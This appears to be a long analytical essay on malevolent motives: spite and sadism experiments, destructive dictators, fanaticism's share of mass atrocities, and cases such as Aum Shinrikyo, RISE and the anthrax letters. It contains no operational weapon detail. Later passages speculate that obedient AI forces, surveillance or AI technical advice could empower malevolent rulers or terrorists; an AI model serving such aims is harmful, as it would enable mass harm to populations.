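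This fits the definition of sadism as wanting others to suffer for its own sake. It does not settle whether sadists enjoy the pain or their power over the person in pain, a distinction Buhler takes from the psychologist Lucy Foulkes. A ruler who mainly enjoyed power might be content with obedient subjects, but one who enjoyed pain would still want them to suffer. The victim in the noise experiment was imaginary, which suggests that sadists need only believe they are hurting someone.

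The pleasure doesn't seem to last, and the sadistic participants tended to feel worse after hurting someone. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Chester compares this to a hangover and suggests that sadists might try to relieve the feeling by looking for another victim. This is only a suggestion, but if it is right, a sadist in power would keep needing more victims.

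### Burning other people's money

Economists study spite by letting people pay to destroy each other's money. The classic experiment appears in Zizzo and Oswald's *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001). As Reason (2002) describes it, players in groups of four started with nearly equal sums and gambled on a computer. Two of them received extra cash, and everyone knew it. Each player could then spend his own money to "burn" other players' winnings anonymously. According to Innovations Report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, players typically won about £10 and paid up to 25p for each pound they burned, a price at which the economists had expected burning to stop.

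In Celse (2021), *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning*, about two-thirds of the players paid to destroy, or "burn", another player's money. When the price of burning rose, the amount burned fell less than proportionally. For example, if the price of burning a pound doubles from 10p to 20p and a player cuts back from burning £5 to £4, he spends 80p instead of 50p. A purely callous player would burn nothing at either price, because he would gain nothing from another player's loss.

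Much of this burning was probably not pure spite. Richer players lost more, and Zizzo and Oswald found that many burners, especially the disadvantaged ones, cared whether the victim deserved the money. Burning an unearned bonus may be an attempt to correct an unfair result. Some players may also have burned because they expected others to burn them. In Zizzo's follow-up, *Fear the Evil Eye*, only one randomly chosen player's decisions took effect. Almost half still burned, and they destroyed about 23% of the other players' earnings.

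The "joy of destruction" game removes the inequality. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008), two players each receive some money and decide at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. Destroying it neither earns nor costs them anything. According to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of such games, players who happened to receive less were no more destructive, so envy does not explain the results.

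The wider evidence on price is mixed. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies of several kinds of game, with 24,086 participants. They destroyed other people's money in about 30% of the decisions where they could. In the money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, having to pay made people less likely to destroy anything, but did not clearly reduce the average amount destroyed. Across all the games, it had no clear effect. The studies varied too much to test whether a higher price had a bigger effect, so the paper could compare only free destruction with costly destruction. The sums in such games are also small, so the results reveal little about what people would do if they stood to lose a year's salary or their freedom.

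### Secrecy and excuses

Abbink and Sadrieh ran an open and a hidden version of their game. In the open version, a player could see whether his partner had destroyed his money. In the hidden version, a random draw might also destroy it, so a partner who destroyed it could pass the loss off as chance. Players destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version, and Abbink and Sadrieh report almost 40% in the hidden one.

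Fear of retaliation was another deterrent in the open version, since the game lasted several rounds and victims retaliated at once. In *The moral costs of nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2011) removed this deterrent by having people play only once. They also charged players one unit for every five they destroyed. Jeon and Mago report that 25.8% of players in this experiment chose to destroy when the loss could be blamed on chance, and 10% when it could not. Retaliation was impossible in both versions, so shame or guilt probably explains the lower rate.

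Excuses also make ordinary selfishness more common. Jeon and Mago compare the hidden game to a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, in which people could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About a quarter took the $6. In another version, people did not know whether taking the $6 would leave the stranger with $1 or $5. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but almost half did not.

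These people behaved differently from money burners. Someone who wants to hurt the stranger has a reason to click, because otherwise he might help the stranger by accident, while someone who wants the extra dollar but would feel bad about the harm has a reason not to click. Even those who knowingly took the $6 may still have cared a little about the stranger, because anyone whose *w* (the weight a person gives to someone else's gain) is below 0.25 would prefer taking $6 and leaving $1 to an equal split.

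People also harm others more often when they can gain from it. In the contests that Karakostas and colleagues reviewed, players could improve their chances of winning a prize by sabotaging rivals, for example by underreporting a rival's score. They did so in 48% of decisions, compared with 23% in money-burning games and 34% in joy-of-destruction games. The games differ in other ways, but the gap fits the view that ambition causes more everyday harm than malice.

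Acting in a group can also hide who is responsible for harm. Jeon and Mago report that Bauer and colleagues gave destruction games to more than 10,000 people, including nationally representative samples of adults. Destruction rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided in a group and nobody could trace the decision to one person. It fell sharply when the group had to discuss and justify what it did.

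Secrecy does not always triple destruction. In Vorlaufer's study of 480 people in rural Namibia, 15.8% destroyed money when they had to tell the experimenter in person, 29.8% did when they were anonymous only to each other, and 19.4% did when not even the experimenter could identify them. Across the 95 studies, Karakostas and colleagues found no clear difference between destruction that victims could observe and hidden destruction. Abbink and Herrmann's direct comparison is stronger evidence, because the two versions of their experiment were otherwise alike.

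### Fear, revenge and punishment

In Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, 56.3% of those who destroyed their partner's money expected their partner to do the same. Both players chose at once, so destroying the partner's money could not protect their own. Those who expected an attack seem to have been taking revenge in advance. About 11% of all players destroyed money without expecting an attack. Chowdhury, Jeon and Mago also found a rate of about 11% in an online game where destruction was free and the victim could not retaliate.

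Fear can cause far more harm when striking first does protect people. In a game designed by Abbink and de Haan, two players earned money over several rounds, and a player could pay to wipe out the other's earnings and leave him unable to strike back. When both players could do this, 77.8% of the games ended in destruction, compared with none when only one could. Simunovic and colleagues ran a simpler version in which about half the players struck when both could and 4% when only one could. When they added a way to defend oneself, most of the people who would have attacked chose to defend instead, which a sadist would have had no reason to do.

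Other experiments have studied people who punish those who help the group. In *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had groups of four play the same game in 16 cities. Players decided how much to pay into a common fund that benefited the whole group, and could then pay to fine one another. People everywhere fined freeloaders. In some cities they fined generous contributors about as heavily, and in others hardly at all. Fines on generous contributors were heavier in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms of civic cooperation.

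Spite is not the only possible reason to fine someone for generosity. The game had several rounds, so a freeloader might suspect the generous players of having fined him earlier and want revenge. Jeon and Mago cite research suggesting that such punishment can also win status. Karakostas and colleagues excluded games with a single stage of punishment from their analysis because the motives are hard to separate. A player who fines an average contributor, for instance, may be trying to make him contribute more. The differences between cities suggest that local customs strongly affect how often people act on hostile motives.

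### From small harms to mass harm

In Abbink and Herrmann's game, anyone who paid only to hurt his partner must have had a *w* of −0.2 or lower. If he felt the same about strangers and large sums outside the laboratory, he would give up £10,000 to make a stranger lose anything over £50,000. Hardly anyone does this, so we can't predict how people would use a terrible weapon by scaling up what they do with small sums in an experiment. Someone who burns £2 of a stranger's money in the laboratory also knows that the stranger will go home unhurt and that the experimenter has allowed it.

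Some of the destruction is also easy to prevent. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Blackwell and Diamond in which 22% of participants destroyed money, but none did if they had hugged beforehand. Müller and colleagues reduced destruction to almost zero by describing the money as the group's common property, and also reduced it by giving people something else to do. People who lose the wish to harm this easily would be unlikely to keep working on a biological weapon for months.

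Boredom probably explains some of the rest. In online experiments by Pfattheicher and colleagues, participants watched boring or interesting videos and could change another person's pay. Boredom led even the least sadistic people to cut pay when that was the only option, but it led only the more sadistic to do so when they could also raise it. Some people may just like to influence what happens. In a study of Namibian herders by Prediger and colleagues, 16% of those who destroyed someone's money also contributed more than average to a shared fund.

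A class of 71 students can show whether sadism is linked to a preference for killing bugs, but experiments, like surveys, have far too few participants to be likely to include anyone who wants to kill everybody.

The results do not seem to depend on using students as subjects. About 32% of the Namibian herders paid to reduce someone else's income, and the rate was higher where grazing was poor (40%) than where it was better (23%). Karakostas and colleagues found more destruction in field experiments than in laboratories. They also found that published studies reported somewhat less destruction than unpublished ones, so journals do not seem to be selecting the most shocking results. Masclet and Rebière found that people destroyed only slightly less when the money was real than when it was imaginary. But the real sums were small, so this comparison does not show how people would act if a life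 were at stake.

A better reply is that these experiments are meant to compare motives, not to count potential mass murderers. Changing only the price or only the secrecy can show whether each makes people more or less willing to hurt others, even if the size of the effect differs elsewhere. People also do serious harm outside the lab that is easy, anonymous and unprovoked. Buhler gives the example of internet trolls who send flashing images to people with epilepsy, hoping to cause a seizure. This is far worse than burning a stranger's winnings, and the trolls, unlike participants in the experiments, aren't paid for taking part.

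## The historical record of destructive leaders

Some rulers have had the power to kill a million people and have used it. Their lives are the most direct evidence of what destructive motives lead to when someone has the means, because no participant in a laboratory experiment has that power. The evidence is hard to interpret because there have been few such rulers and none of them took a personality test.

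### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Althaus and Baumann base their view of the three dictators partly on how these men treated individual victims. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing people and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture and imitated what the victims went through. After plotters tried to kill Hitler in 1944, he had them hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that Hitler "loved the film" and had it shown repeatedly.

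This looks like sadism, because the cruelty went beyond any political purpose. A callous ruler would want the plotters dead, and might want others to hear that they had died badly, but he would have no reason to watch the film twice. Revenge could explain Hitler's pleasure as well as sadism could, since these men had tried to kill him. Revenge is a less likely explanation of Mao's pleasure. But the victims in these episodes were a tiny fraction of the people the three men killed, so the episodes don't show that sadism caused the rest of the deaths.

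Comparing leaders in similar positions is a better test of whether personality mattered. Althaus and Baumann point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. They also name autocrats, such as Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew, whose policies were relatively beneficial. The Soviet comparison is imperfect because Khrushchev inherited a state whose supposed enemies Stalin had already killed or terrorised. Still, their shared ideology can't by itself explain why Stalin did so much more harm than the other two.

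Another problem is that we judge these personalities after the crimes. Althaus and Baumann accept that historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. Opinions from the time would avoid this bias, but many were favourable. Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Churchill thought this foolish but believed that he could trust Stalin. Althaus and Baumann conclude that people are bad at detecting malevolence. It could also be that the signs were weaker than they now appear, or that the politicians were being diplomatic about an ally.

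### Malignant narcissism

Writers on dictators often describe them as malignant narcissists. The psychiatrist Otto Kernberg used this term for narcissists who are also paranoid, antisocial and untroubled by their own aggression. According to the website Narcissus and the Child, Jerrold Post applied the concept to political leaders and found similar patterns under Saddam Hussein, Kim Jong-il and Idi Amin. On this view, such a leader always needs enemies, and his ideology only determines who they are.

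In *Why Tyrants Go Too Far*, Glad (2002) considers why tyrants who were shrewd enough to win power go on to undermine themselves. Stalin, one of Glad's cases, undermined himself by purging the Red Army, which left it desperately weak when the Nazis invaded four years later (Leader Maynard, *Ideology and Mass Killing*, 2022).

If paranoia drove Stalin's killings, there is less reason to hope that a callous ruler would become kinder once he was secure, because a paranoid ruler never feels secure. He could have a *w* of zero, giving other people's welfare neither positive nor negative weight, and still kill indefinitely because he would see some benefit to himself in each death.

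Diagnosing a dictator from a distance is unreliable, however. The Kirkus review of *Tyrannical Minds*, a 2019 book by the science writer Dean Haycock, notes that even intelligence services profile foreign leaders without adequate data or interviews. A dictator's fears may also be reasonable, since some of Hitler's officers did try to kill him. And the traits alone don't produce a tyrant. Many people with Stalin's personality have presumably never held power. According to a summary by the book's distributor, Simon & Schuster, Haycock argues that a future tyrant must also have a childhood that strengthens these traits and come of age in an unstable country.

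### Expert ratings of strongmen

Political scientists have tried to study living leaders more systematically. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) uses ratings of 157 candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. More than 1,800 scholars of elections took part, and about six rated each candidate. Nai and Toros picked out 14 successful right-wing politicians whom observers often call autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Rodrigo Duterte. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

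| Trait | 14 autocrats | Other right-wing candidates | All non-autocrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.99 | 2.77 |
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.55 | 2.15 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.45 | 2.18 |

The autocrats scored higher on all three traits, even compared with others on the right, although chance might explain the small gap in Machiavellianism in that comparison. Politicians in general also scored high on narcissism, and Emmanuel Macron was among those who scored above 3.5.

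The ratings may partly measure reputation. If a president boasts of extrajudicial killings, the same boast will lead observers to see him as an autocrat and experts to see him as callous. The experts leaned slightly to the left, and they rated each trait using only two statements. A single dimension, running roughly from calm and friendly to dark and hostile, accounted for 53% of the variation across eight traits. The traits may really occur together, or experts may mostly have recorded how much they disliked someone. Nai and Toros checked some of the ratings against students' ratings and newspaper descriptions and found that they largely agreed. But students and experts read the same newspapers, so all three sources could reflect the same reputation.

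The study covers only candidates in competitive elections, so it includes no one comparable to Stalin or Mao, the kind of leader who matters most here. It also did not measure sadism. At most, it suggests that callous and self-important people are overrepresented among leaders who want fewer limits on their power.

### Patience and impulse

Rising to lead a country usually takes many years, and one outburst can end a career. Suppose that two equally callous politicians each need 20 years to reach power. The impulsive one has a 10% chance each year of ruining himself through a crime or a scandal, and the patient one has a 1% chance. The impulsive politician has a 12% chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 82% for the patient one. Even if there were five impulsive politicians for every patient one, most of those who lasted would be patient.

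Self-control also lets a callous person pursue a long plan and hide it. Hitler tried to seize power by force in 1923 and failed. He then decided that his party would have to "hold our noses" and enter parliament, and he became chancellor in 1933. Many dictators have successfully presented themselves as selfless servants of their people.

But impulsiveness doesn't always keep people from power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as often patient in pursuing their plans, but adds that Hitler, Mao and many other fanatical dictators were sometimes rather impatient. The experts in Nai and Toros' study rated the autocrats as less emotionally stable than other candidates (1.60 against 2.26) and about as conscientious. Individuals varied greatly. Trump had the lowest score for conscientiousness of all 157 candidates, while the University of Amsterdam (2020), where Nai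 works, notes that Putin scored relatively high on strategic planning. These figures can't show how many impulsive people failed before they could run in a national election, because the study only covered candidates. They do suggest that voters will sometimes forgive behaviour that would ruin a secret conspiracy.

### Ideological fanaticism

Some destructive people are not callous in the ordinary sense, because they care intensely about their own side. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by three features that reinforce each other:

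- **Absolute certainty.** The fanatic has found an authority that can't be wrong, such as a holy book, a party or a leader. A Khmer Rouge slogan described the organisation as one "that cannot make mistakes".
- **A division of humanity into good and evil.** He is devoted to "us" and hates "them", and "them" may include anyone who disagrees on a point of doctrine. ISIS murdered other Muslims for being insufficiently pious.
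- **Willingness to use any means.** He believes that victory will save the world, so nothing done to achieve it can be wrong.

The most dangerous fanatics are dogmatic, hate their enemies and are willing to use violence. A Nazi who assigned probabilities to his beliefs might change his mind, and someone who hated his enemies but rejected violence would do them little harm. Strong moral convictions alone don't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King's views were radical for his time, but he was open to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

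Fanatics differ from malevolent people in *w*, the weight they give to another person's welfare. A fanatic may have a very high *w* for his comrades and a very negative one for his enemies, while a callous person has a *w* near zero for almost everyone but himself. Fanatics will therefore sometimes die for their cause, as kamikaze pilots did, whereas a serial killer like Ted Bundy had no cause to die for. The essay on fanaticism also suggests that malevolent people are easier to buy off and that many of them wish they were different, while fanatics are more likely to approve of their own hatred.

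Leaders of fanatical movements usually seem to have been both fanatical and malevolent. Narcissism may lead a man to invent an ideology with himself at its centre, and psychopathy may help him enforce it. His devoted followers then overlook his character. Althaus and Baumann cite studies linking dark traits to support for political violence, and they think the traits mostly cause the ideology rather than the reverse, since beliefs change more easily than personalities. However, Hitler set out his beliefs in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he took power, so they were not a pretext he adopted in office.

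The followers are usually much more ordinary. Leader Maynard reports that five decades of research have found little mental illness among the perpetrators of mass killings. Secret police forces and armies have sometimes tried to weed out sadists and psychopaths. Most perpetrators were not forced to kill under threat of being shot. A personality test for sadism would therefore have missed most of the people who carried out the twentieth century's atrocities, although it might have caught some of those who ordered them.

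### Counting atrocities

The essay on fanaticism estimates how much fanaticism has mattered using a dataset of 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The dataset includes intentional mass killing and leaves out accidental famines and epidemics. The ten deadliest events account for 181 million of the deaths, or 68%.

The essay attributes eight of these ten largely to fanaticism. They include the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the killings under Stalin and Mao, and the Second World War, which the dataset splits into three events. The two exceptions are the First World War, which it attributes mainly to competition between states, and King Leopold's Congo.

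A second analysis covers events that each killed more than 500,000 people, 253 million in all. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of these deaths (69%) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16%). The remaining 15% fall in neither group. Totalitarian regimes accounted for 60% of the deaths and democracies for less than 3%.

The coding involves a lot of judgement, as the essay acknowledges. Counting the Second World War as one event would free two places in the top ten for other events. Adjusting for world population would probably bring the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and reduce the number of fanatical events from eight to seven. The finding that fanatical events account for most of the deaths is harder to overturn. About 48 million deaths would have to move out of the fanatical group before its share fell below half, and moving the whole Taiping Rebellion, which killed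 twenty million or more, would not be enough.

A more serious problem is that the essay attributes an atrocity to fanaticism if fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes. It also says that the pursuit of power was present in essentially all atrocities, so ambition might meet the same test in all ten of the worst cases. The figures are good evidence that fanaticism is often involved in mass killing, but they don't show that it matters more than ambition or a leader's cruelty.

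The essay also uses the term "fanaticism" broadly. Even in its two exceptions, it finds some fanaticism, namely nationalism and colonial racism. After it was published, a reader brought up the anti-communist massacres in Indonesia in 1965–66, which killed 500,000 to a million people with Western encouragement. One of the essay's writers replied that fanatical anti-communism was largely to blame. That may be true, but if every hatred strong enough to produce a massacre counts as fanaticism, the finding that fanatics commit most massacres is unsurprising.

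### Greed, conviction and cruelty

Leopold II of Belgium owned the Congo Free State personally from 1885 to 1908 and grew rich from its ivory and rubber. His agents set quotas and forced villagers to meet them, often by taking hostages. His soldiers cut off people's hands. Nobody kept a proper count of the dead, but historians generally estimate that millions died from violence, hunger and disease.

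Leopold never visited the Congo, and the system didn't require him to want anyone there to suffer. If he could have collected the rubber as cheaply without violence, he would have had no reason to use it. His *w* for the Congolese only had to be close to zero. The Congo shows that callous self-interest can kill on the same scale as fanaticism when the victims' labour is valuable and nobody protects them. It also fits the prediction that callous people respond to consequences for themselves. Leopold gave up the colony after an international campaign against him, but too late to help most of his victims.

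The Taiping Rebellion had a religious motive rather than a financial one. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, believed that he was the younger brother of Jesus and had a mission to rid the world of demons. More than twenty million people died in the war that followed, and nobody could have ended it by offering Hong money.

None of the ten worst atrocities is a comparable case for sadism. The clearest examples of it, like Hitler's film, are cruelties within atrocities that had other causes. This doesn't show that sadism is harmless. The dataset classifies killers only as fanatical or non-fanatical, so it doesn't record sadism. Death counts are also a poor measure of what a sadist wants, since he needs living victims. The essay makes a similar point about North Korea, which has caused relatively few deaths in recent decades (a few hundred thousand). Most of its 26 million people live in misery, and the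 state tortures prisoners in a network of camps.

### The deaths left out

The dataset leaves out the famines in British India, which killed 25–30 million people, and the famine during Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million, on the grounds that nobody intended these deaths. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but the dataset leaves out most of these deaths, mainly because they came before 1800.

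These choices affect the comparison between motives. A slave trader wants money, and an official who lets a province starve may not care enough to feed it. Callousness usually looks like this, so counting only intended deaths tends to undercount the victims of callousness. The table shows how the shares change if the excluded deaths are added back, using 30 million for each addition.

| Deaths counted | Fanatical | Non-fanatical |
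|---|---|---|
| As published | 69% | 16% |
| Adding both famines, with Mao's as fanatical | 65% | 22% |
| Adding both famines, with neither as fanatical | 56% | 32% |
| Adding the slave trades as well | 51% | 38% |

Fanatics remain responsible for about half the deaths even in the last row, where every choice reduces their share. But the ratio of deaths caused by fanatics to deaths caused by non-fanatics falls from more than 4:1 to about 4:3.

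The essay defends its rule by arguing that intentional deaths show what people want for its own sake, which will matter more as technology improves. With advanced AI, a government could presumably prevent famine easily, so any remaining mass suffering would exist because somebody wanted it. When a reader called the method circular, one of the essay's writers replied that people can also kill intentionally for strategy or plunder, as in the two exceptions, so most of the worst killers did not have to turn out to be fanatics.

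The reply about circularity is convincing, but the argument about technology is only partly so. Feeding everyone might cost a future ruler almost nothing, so he would do it if he had even a tiny positive *w*, but if his *w* were exactly zero, he would let people starve to save a penny. The argument also works less well for slavery than for famine, because a ruler might profit from suffering he didn't want. The essay raises the concern that a future regime could exploit digital minds in ways that are efficient but agonising.

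### Conquerors and circumstances

Another reader objected that the Mongols killed on an enormous scale without much ideology. They wanted an empire, so removing fanaticism would have stopped Hitler but not Genghis Khan. The dataset can't be used to test this because it starts about six centuries after the Mongol conquests.

The reply was that Genghis may have believed heaven had destined him to rule the world, and that preventing eight of the ten worst recent atrocities would be worthwhile anyway. The reader answered that the early Mongol Empire tolerated other religions, which does make holy war an unlikely explanation. The reply also made a better point, that a pure conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer forever and may accept a bargain. This is a good argument about extreme suffering, but it is less reassuring about a permanent dictatorship, because that is what a conqueror wants.

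The same reader proposed that imbalances of power cause atrocities, whatever the stronger side believes. The Mongols had a superior way of fighting, and European colonisers had better weapons than the people they conquered. The essay's defender pointed out that the period after the Cold War was relatively peaceful even though the United States had overwhelming power. Both could be right, since an imbalance gives the stronger side the opportunity to commit atrocities, and its motives affect how it uses its power.

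Statistical work supports a mixture of causes. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, models killers as wanting territory, while their group identity affects how much they care about the people who live there. In this model, greed gives a group a reason to take its neighbours' land, and hatred makes it more willing to kill them for it. Using data for 1800–2020, Eswaran finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity.

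Many scholars of mass killing are more sceptical of ideology as an explanation. Some think leaders kill civilians because it helps them win wars or stay in power. Others stress orders, routine and peer pressure. Leader Maynard replies that most wars and crises pass without mass killing, so circumstances can't be the whole explanation. He also argues that what leaders see as a threat depends on their beliefs. In Guatemala, the army responded to a left-wing insurgency by massacring Maya communities. This drove many Maya to join the guerrillas, so the massacres made sense only to people who already saw the whole Maya population as an enemy.

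However, Leader Maynard argues that most killers are driven mainly by the belief that their victims are dangerous, guilty and impossible to deal with in any other way, rather than by utopian goals or extraordinary hatred. These beliefs are distorted versions of the reasons any country gives for having an army. If so, many intentional deaths are not good evidence that the killers wanted those deaths for their own sake, because they saw them as a means to safety.

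Circumstances also help explain who ends up in charge. Someone reluctant to murder rivals is at a disadvantage in a revolution, and power may make whoever wins it worse. Althaus and Baumann accept both points, and think fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than leaders' personalities. They concentrate on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability, so their focus is not evidence that malevolence has done more harm than ideology.

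### Rulers who no longer need followers

Every ruler in the dataset depended on other people. Leader Maynard notes that even the most powerful totalitarian regimes couldn't carry out a mass killing through coercion alone, and needed many people to help willingly. Killing is also hard on the killers, at least at first. An ideology that presents the victims as a threat makes it easier to recruit killers and keep them participating.

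Fanatical leaders must have caused some of their share of past deaths because fanaticism helped them recruit followers. That advantage might disappear if a ruler's soldiers and police were obedient AI systems, since he would not need to persuade anyone. Leaders with private motives would gain the most from this change, because greedy and sadistic rulers have always had to find people to do the work and some way to justify it to them. Historical data may therefore understate how much harm such rulers could do in future compared with fanatical ones.

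A ruler's own fanaticism would still matter. According to the essay on fanaticism, a single fanatic in control of superintelligent AI could do astronomical harm without a movement or even a state behind him. His beliefs would also be less likely to cause his defeat. The Nazis drove out Jewish scientists and rejected "Jewish physics", which hampered their attempt to build a nuclear bomb. A fanatic whose AI did accurate physics could keep his prejudices without this handicap. AI could also do the planning for an impulsive ruler, if he let it work undisturbed for long enough.

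The most totalitarian regimes have proved very hard to overthrow from within. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI surveillance would make a revolt even harder, and a ruler who could extend his life or lock in his values might keep his regime going past a normal human lifespan.

Leopold's case is harder to apply to the future. He needed the Congolese because only they could collect his rubber. A modern Leopold with enough robots would have no reason to enslave anyone, so the particular cruelty of the Congo might never happen again. But he would have no reason to keep people alive either, and a *w* of zero would not protect those living on land he wanted.

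## Case studies: people and groups who attempted mass killing

People who try to kill on a large scale without a state's support have to find their own weapons and helpers, and most fail. They often explain themselves at length in sermons, manifestos and recordings, so we can know more about what they wanted than about what some dictators wanted.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo began in the 1980s as a yoga school run by Shoko Asahara. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how Asahara became absorbed in apocalyptic literature and decided that Aum had to bring about the end of the world, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After he and his followers failed to win seats in parliament, they sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine to cause earthquakes. In March 1995, members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring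 thousands.

Aum may not have wanted everyone dead. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed several members after the attack, some of them in prison, and concluded that they didn't. They expected others to start a nuclear war, and they hoped to survive it, rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. Accounts differ on whether Asahara meant to start the war or only to outlive it, but in both versions he needed survivors to rule, so a weapon that killed everyone would have been no use to him.

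The gas attacks also had more ordinary motives, which a gangster with no religious beliefs might have shared. Asahara apparently hoped that attacking the subway would disrupt the police, who were about to raid the cult. The year before, members had gassed a neighbourhood in Matsumoto where judges in a land dispute involving the cult were living.

Former schoolmates remembered Asahara as a bully who used his partial sight to dominate completely blind pupils. A court later convicted him of selling fake medicine. As a guru, he charged followers to drink his blood and had critics and defectors killed. This is good evidence of callousness and narcissism, but weaker evidence of sadism, because the bullying brought him money and status and the killings protected his position.

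Asahara's followers included scientists and doctors, and many had joined in search of enlightenment. He taught that killing a person with bad karma could spare that person's soul from something worse. Someone who believed this could kill a stranger while giving the stranger's welfare a positive *w*. Fear also influenced members, because those who tried to leave risked being murdered. Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon who released gas on one of the trains, later confessed and expressed deep remorse.

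Aum had money, laboratories, trained scientists and several years in which the police mostly left it alone. Its attempts to spread disease still harmed nobody, as far as investigators could tell. The police raided Aum only after the subway attack, and its main obstacle was its own mistakes. This is one of the more worrying facts about the case, because AI can provide technical advice that might help a group avoid such mistakes.

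### RISE

In January 1972, police arrested Allan Schwandner, 19, and Steven Pera, 18, both students at a Chicago college. *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail* (Petaque and Braden, 1978) reports that prosecutors accused the pair, who called their group RISE, of planning to put deadly bacteria in the city's water.

According to a document described by the journalist Koerner, Schwandner thought that the environment could survive only if the human race died out, apart from a few like-minded people who would live in harmony with nature. He planned to recruit a group of eight couples to repopulate the planet. Petaque and Braden describe the aim as creating a "master race", which makes the plan sound more like Nazism than environmentalism, but it had elements of both.

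Like Asahara, the founders of RISE expected to be among the survivors. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that this limited the weapons they could use, because survivors could not repopulate a planet that no longer supported life. It also suggests that the founders' altruism towards nature was mixed with a high opinion of themselves. There is little public evidence about the rest of their personalities, and none that they looked forward to anyone's pain.

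The plot failed because two of the people Schwandner and Pera tried to recruit went to the police. The founders fled to Cuba, where they ended up in prison. Petaque and Braden report that skyjackers expelled from Cuba said Schwandner was beaten to death there in 1974. Pera eventually returned to the United States.

Two teenagers needed recruits for their plot, which put other people in a position to report them, and they were stopped before anyone was hurt. With a chatbot, they might not have needed recruits, though they would still have had to make and spread a disease, which was well beyond them.

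### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After suspecting the wrong scientist for years, the FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court heard the case.

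Many people doubt the FBI's conclusion, including some of Ivins's former colleagues. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Ivins never confessed, and the rest of the case was circumstantial. It included his late nights in the laboratory shortly before the letters went out and what investigators saw as attempts to mislead them.

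If the FBI was right, his motive was probably a mixture of ambition and grievance. The vaccine programme he had spent much of his career on was in trouble, and an anthrax scare would show that the country needed it. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records after his death and also pointed to revenge and a craving for recognition. They found a long history of secret and frightening behaviour. He had broken into the houses of a sorority he was obsessed with, harassed one of its former members for years and told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. In emails written before the attacks, he described depression and paranoid thoughts.

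The letters seem to have been meant to frighten more people than they killed. Some of them told the reader to take penicillin, which someone who wanted as many deaths as possible would be unlikely to do. On the FBI's theory, Ivins did not care enough about the safety of the postal workers who died, so his *w* for them would have been close to zero. The stalking and the poisoning plan look more like malice, but towards particular women who he felt had rejected him.

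Ivins matters here mostly because he already had anthrax and the skill to handle it, whereas Asahara had to assemble a team of scientists, and Schwandner and Pera had to recruit. If Ivins was guilty, one person with fairly ordinary motives and a severe mental disturbance caused more harm with a biological weapon than Aum did, despite its laboratories. He may have been innocent, though, in which case we know almost nothing about the attacker's motives.

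### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured several other people. The clinic was closed, and its embryos survived.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Bartkus believed that nobody should be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) quotes a recording attributed to him: "Basically I'm anti-life." His views, which made a fertility clinic an obvious target, were close to efilism, a small online movement which holds that all life capable of suffering should end.

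In principle, this is the negative utilitarian's compassionate reason for ending the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote in 2023 that no violent group had yet explicitly adopted such a philosophy. Bartkus came close two years later, although he attacked one building rather than humanity. But philosophy alone does not explain the bombing. The Intercept (2025) reports that he directed his readers to the writings of the Sandy Hook school shooter, who murdered twenty young children. Someone who simply hated suffering would be unlikely to recommend those writings. The Intercept also reports that a YouTuber influential among efilists condemned the bombing.

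The New Republic's *The Dark, Nihilistic Philosophy Behind the IVF Clinic Bombing* describes Bartkus's years of suicidal thoughts and his self-disclosed diagnosis of borderline personality disorder. He wrote that the recent death of his best friend had pushed him "over the edge". The Long Beach Post connects her death to the same ideology, and reports that prosecutors charged her boyfriend with murder but thought she might have persuaded him to kill her. Bartkus's father said his son had burned down the family home at age nine, but also said he had not seen him for ten years.

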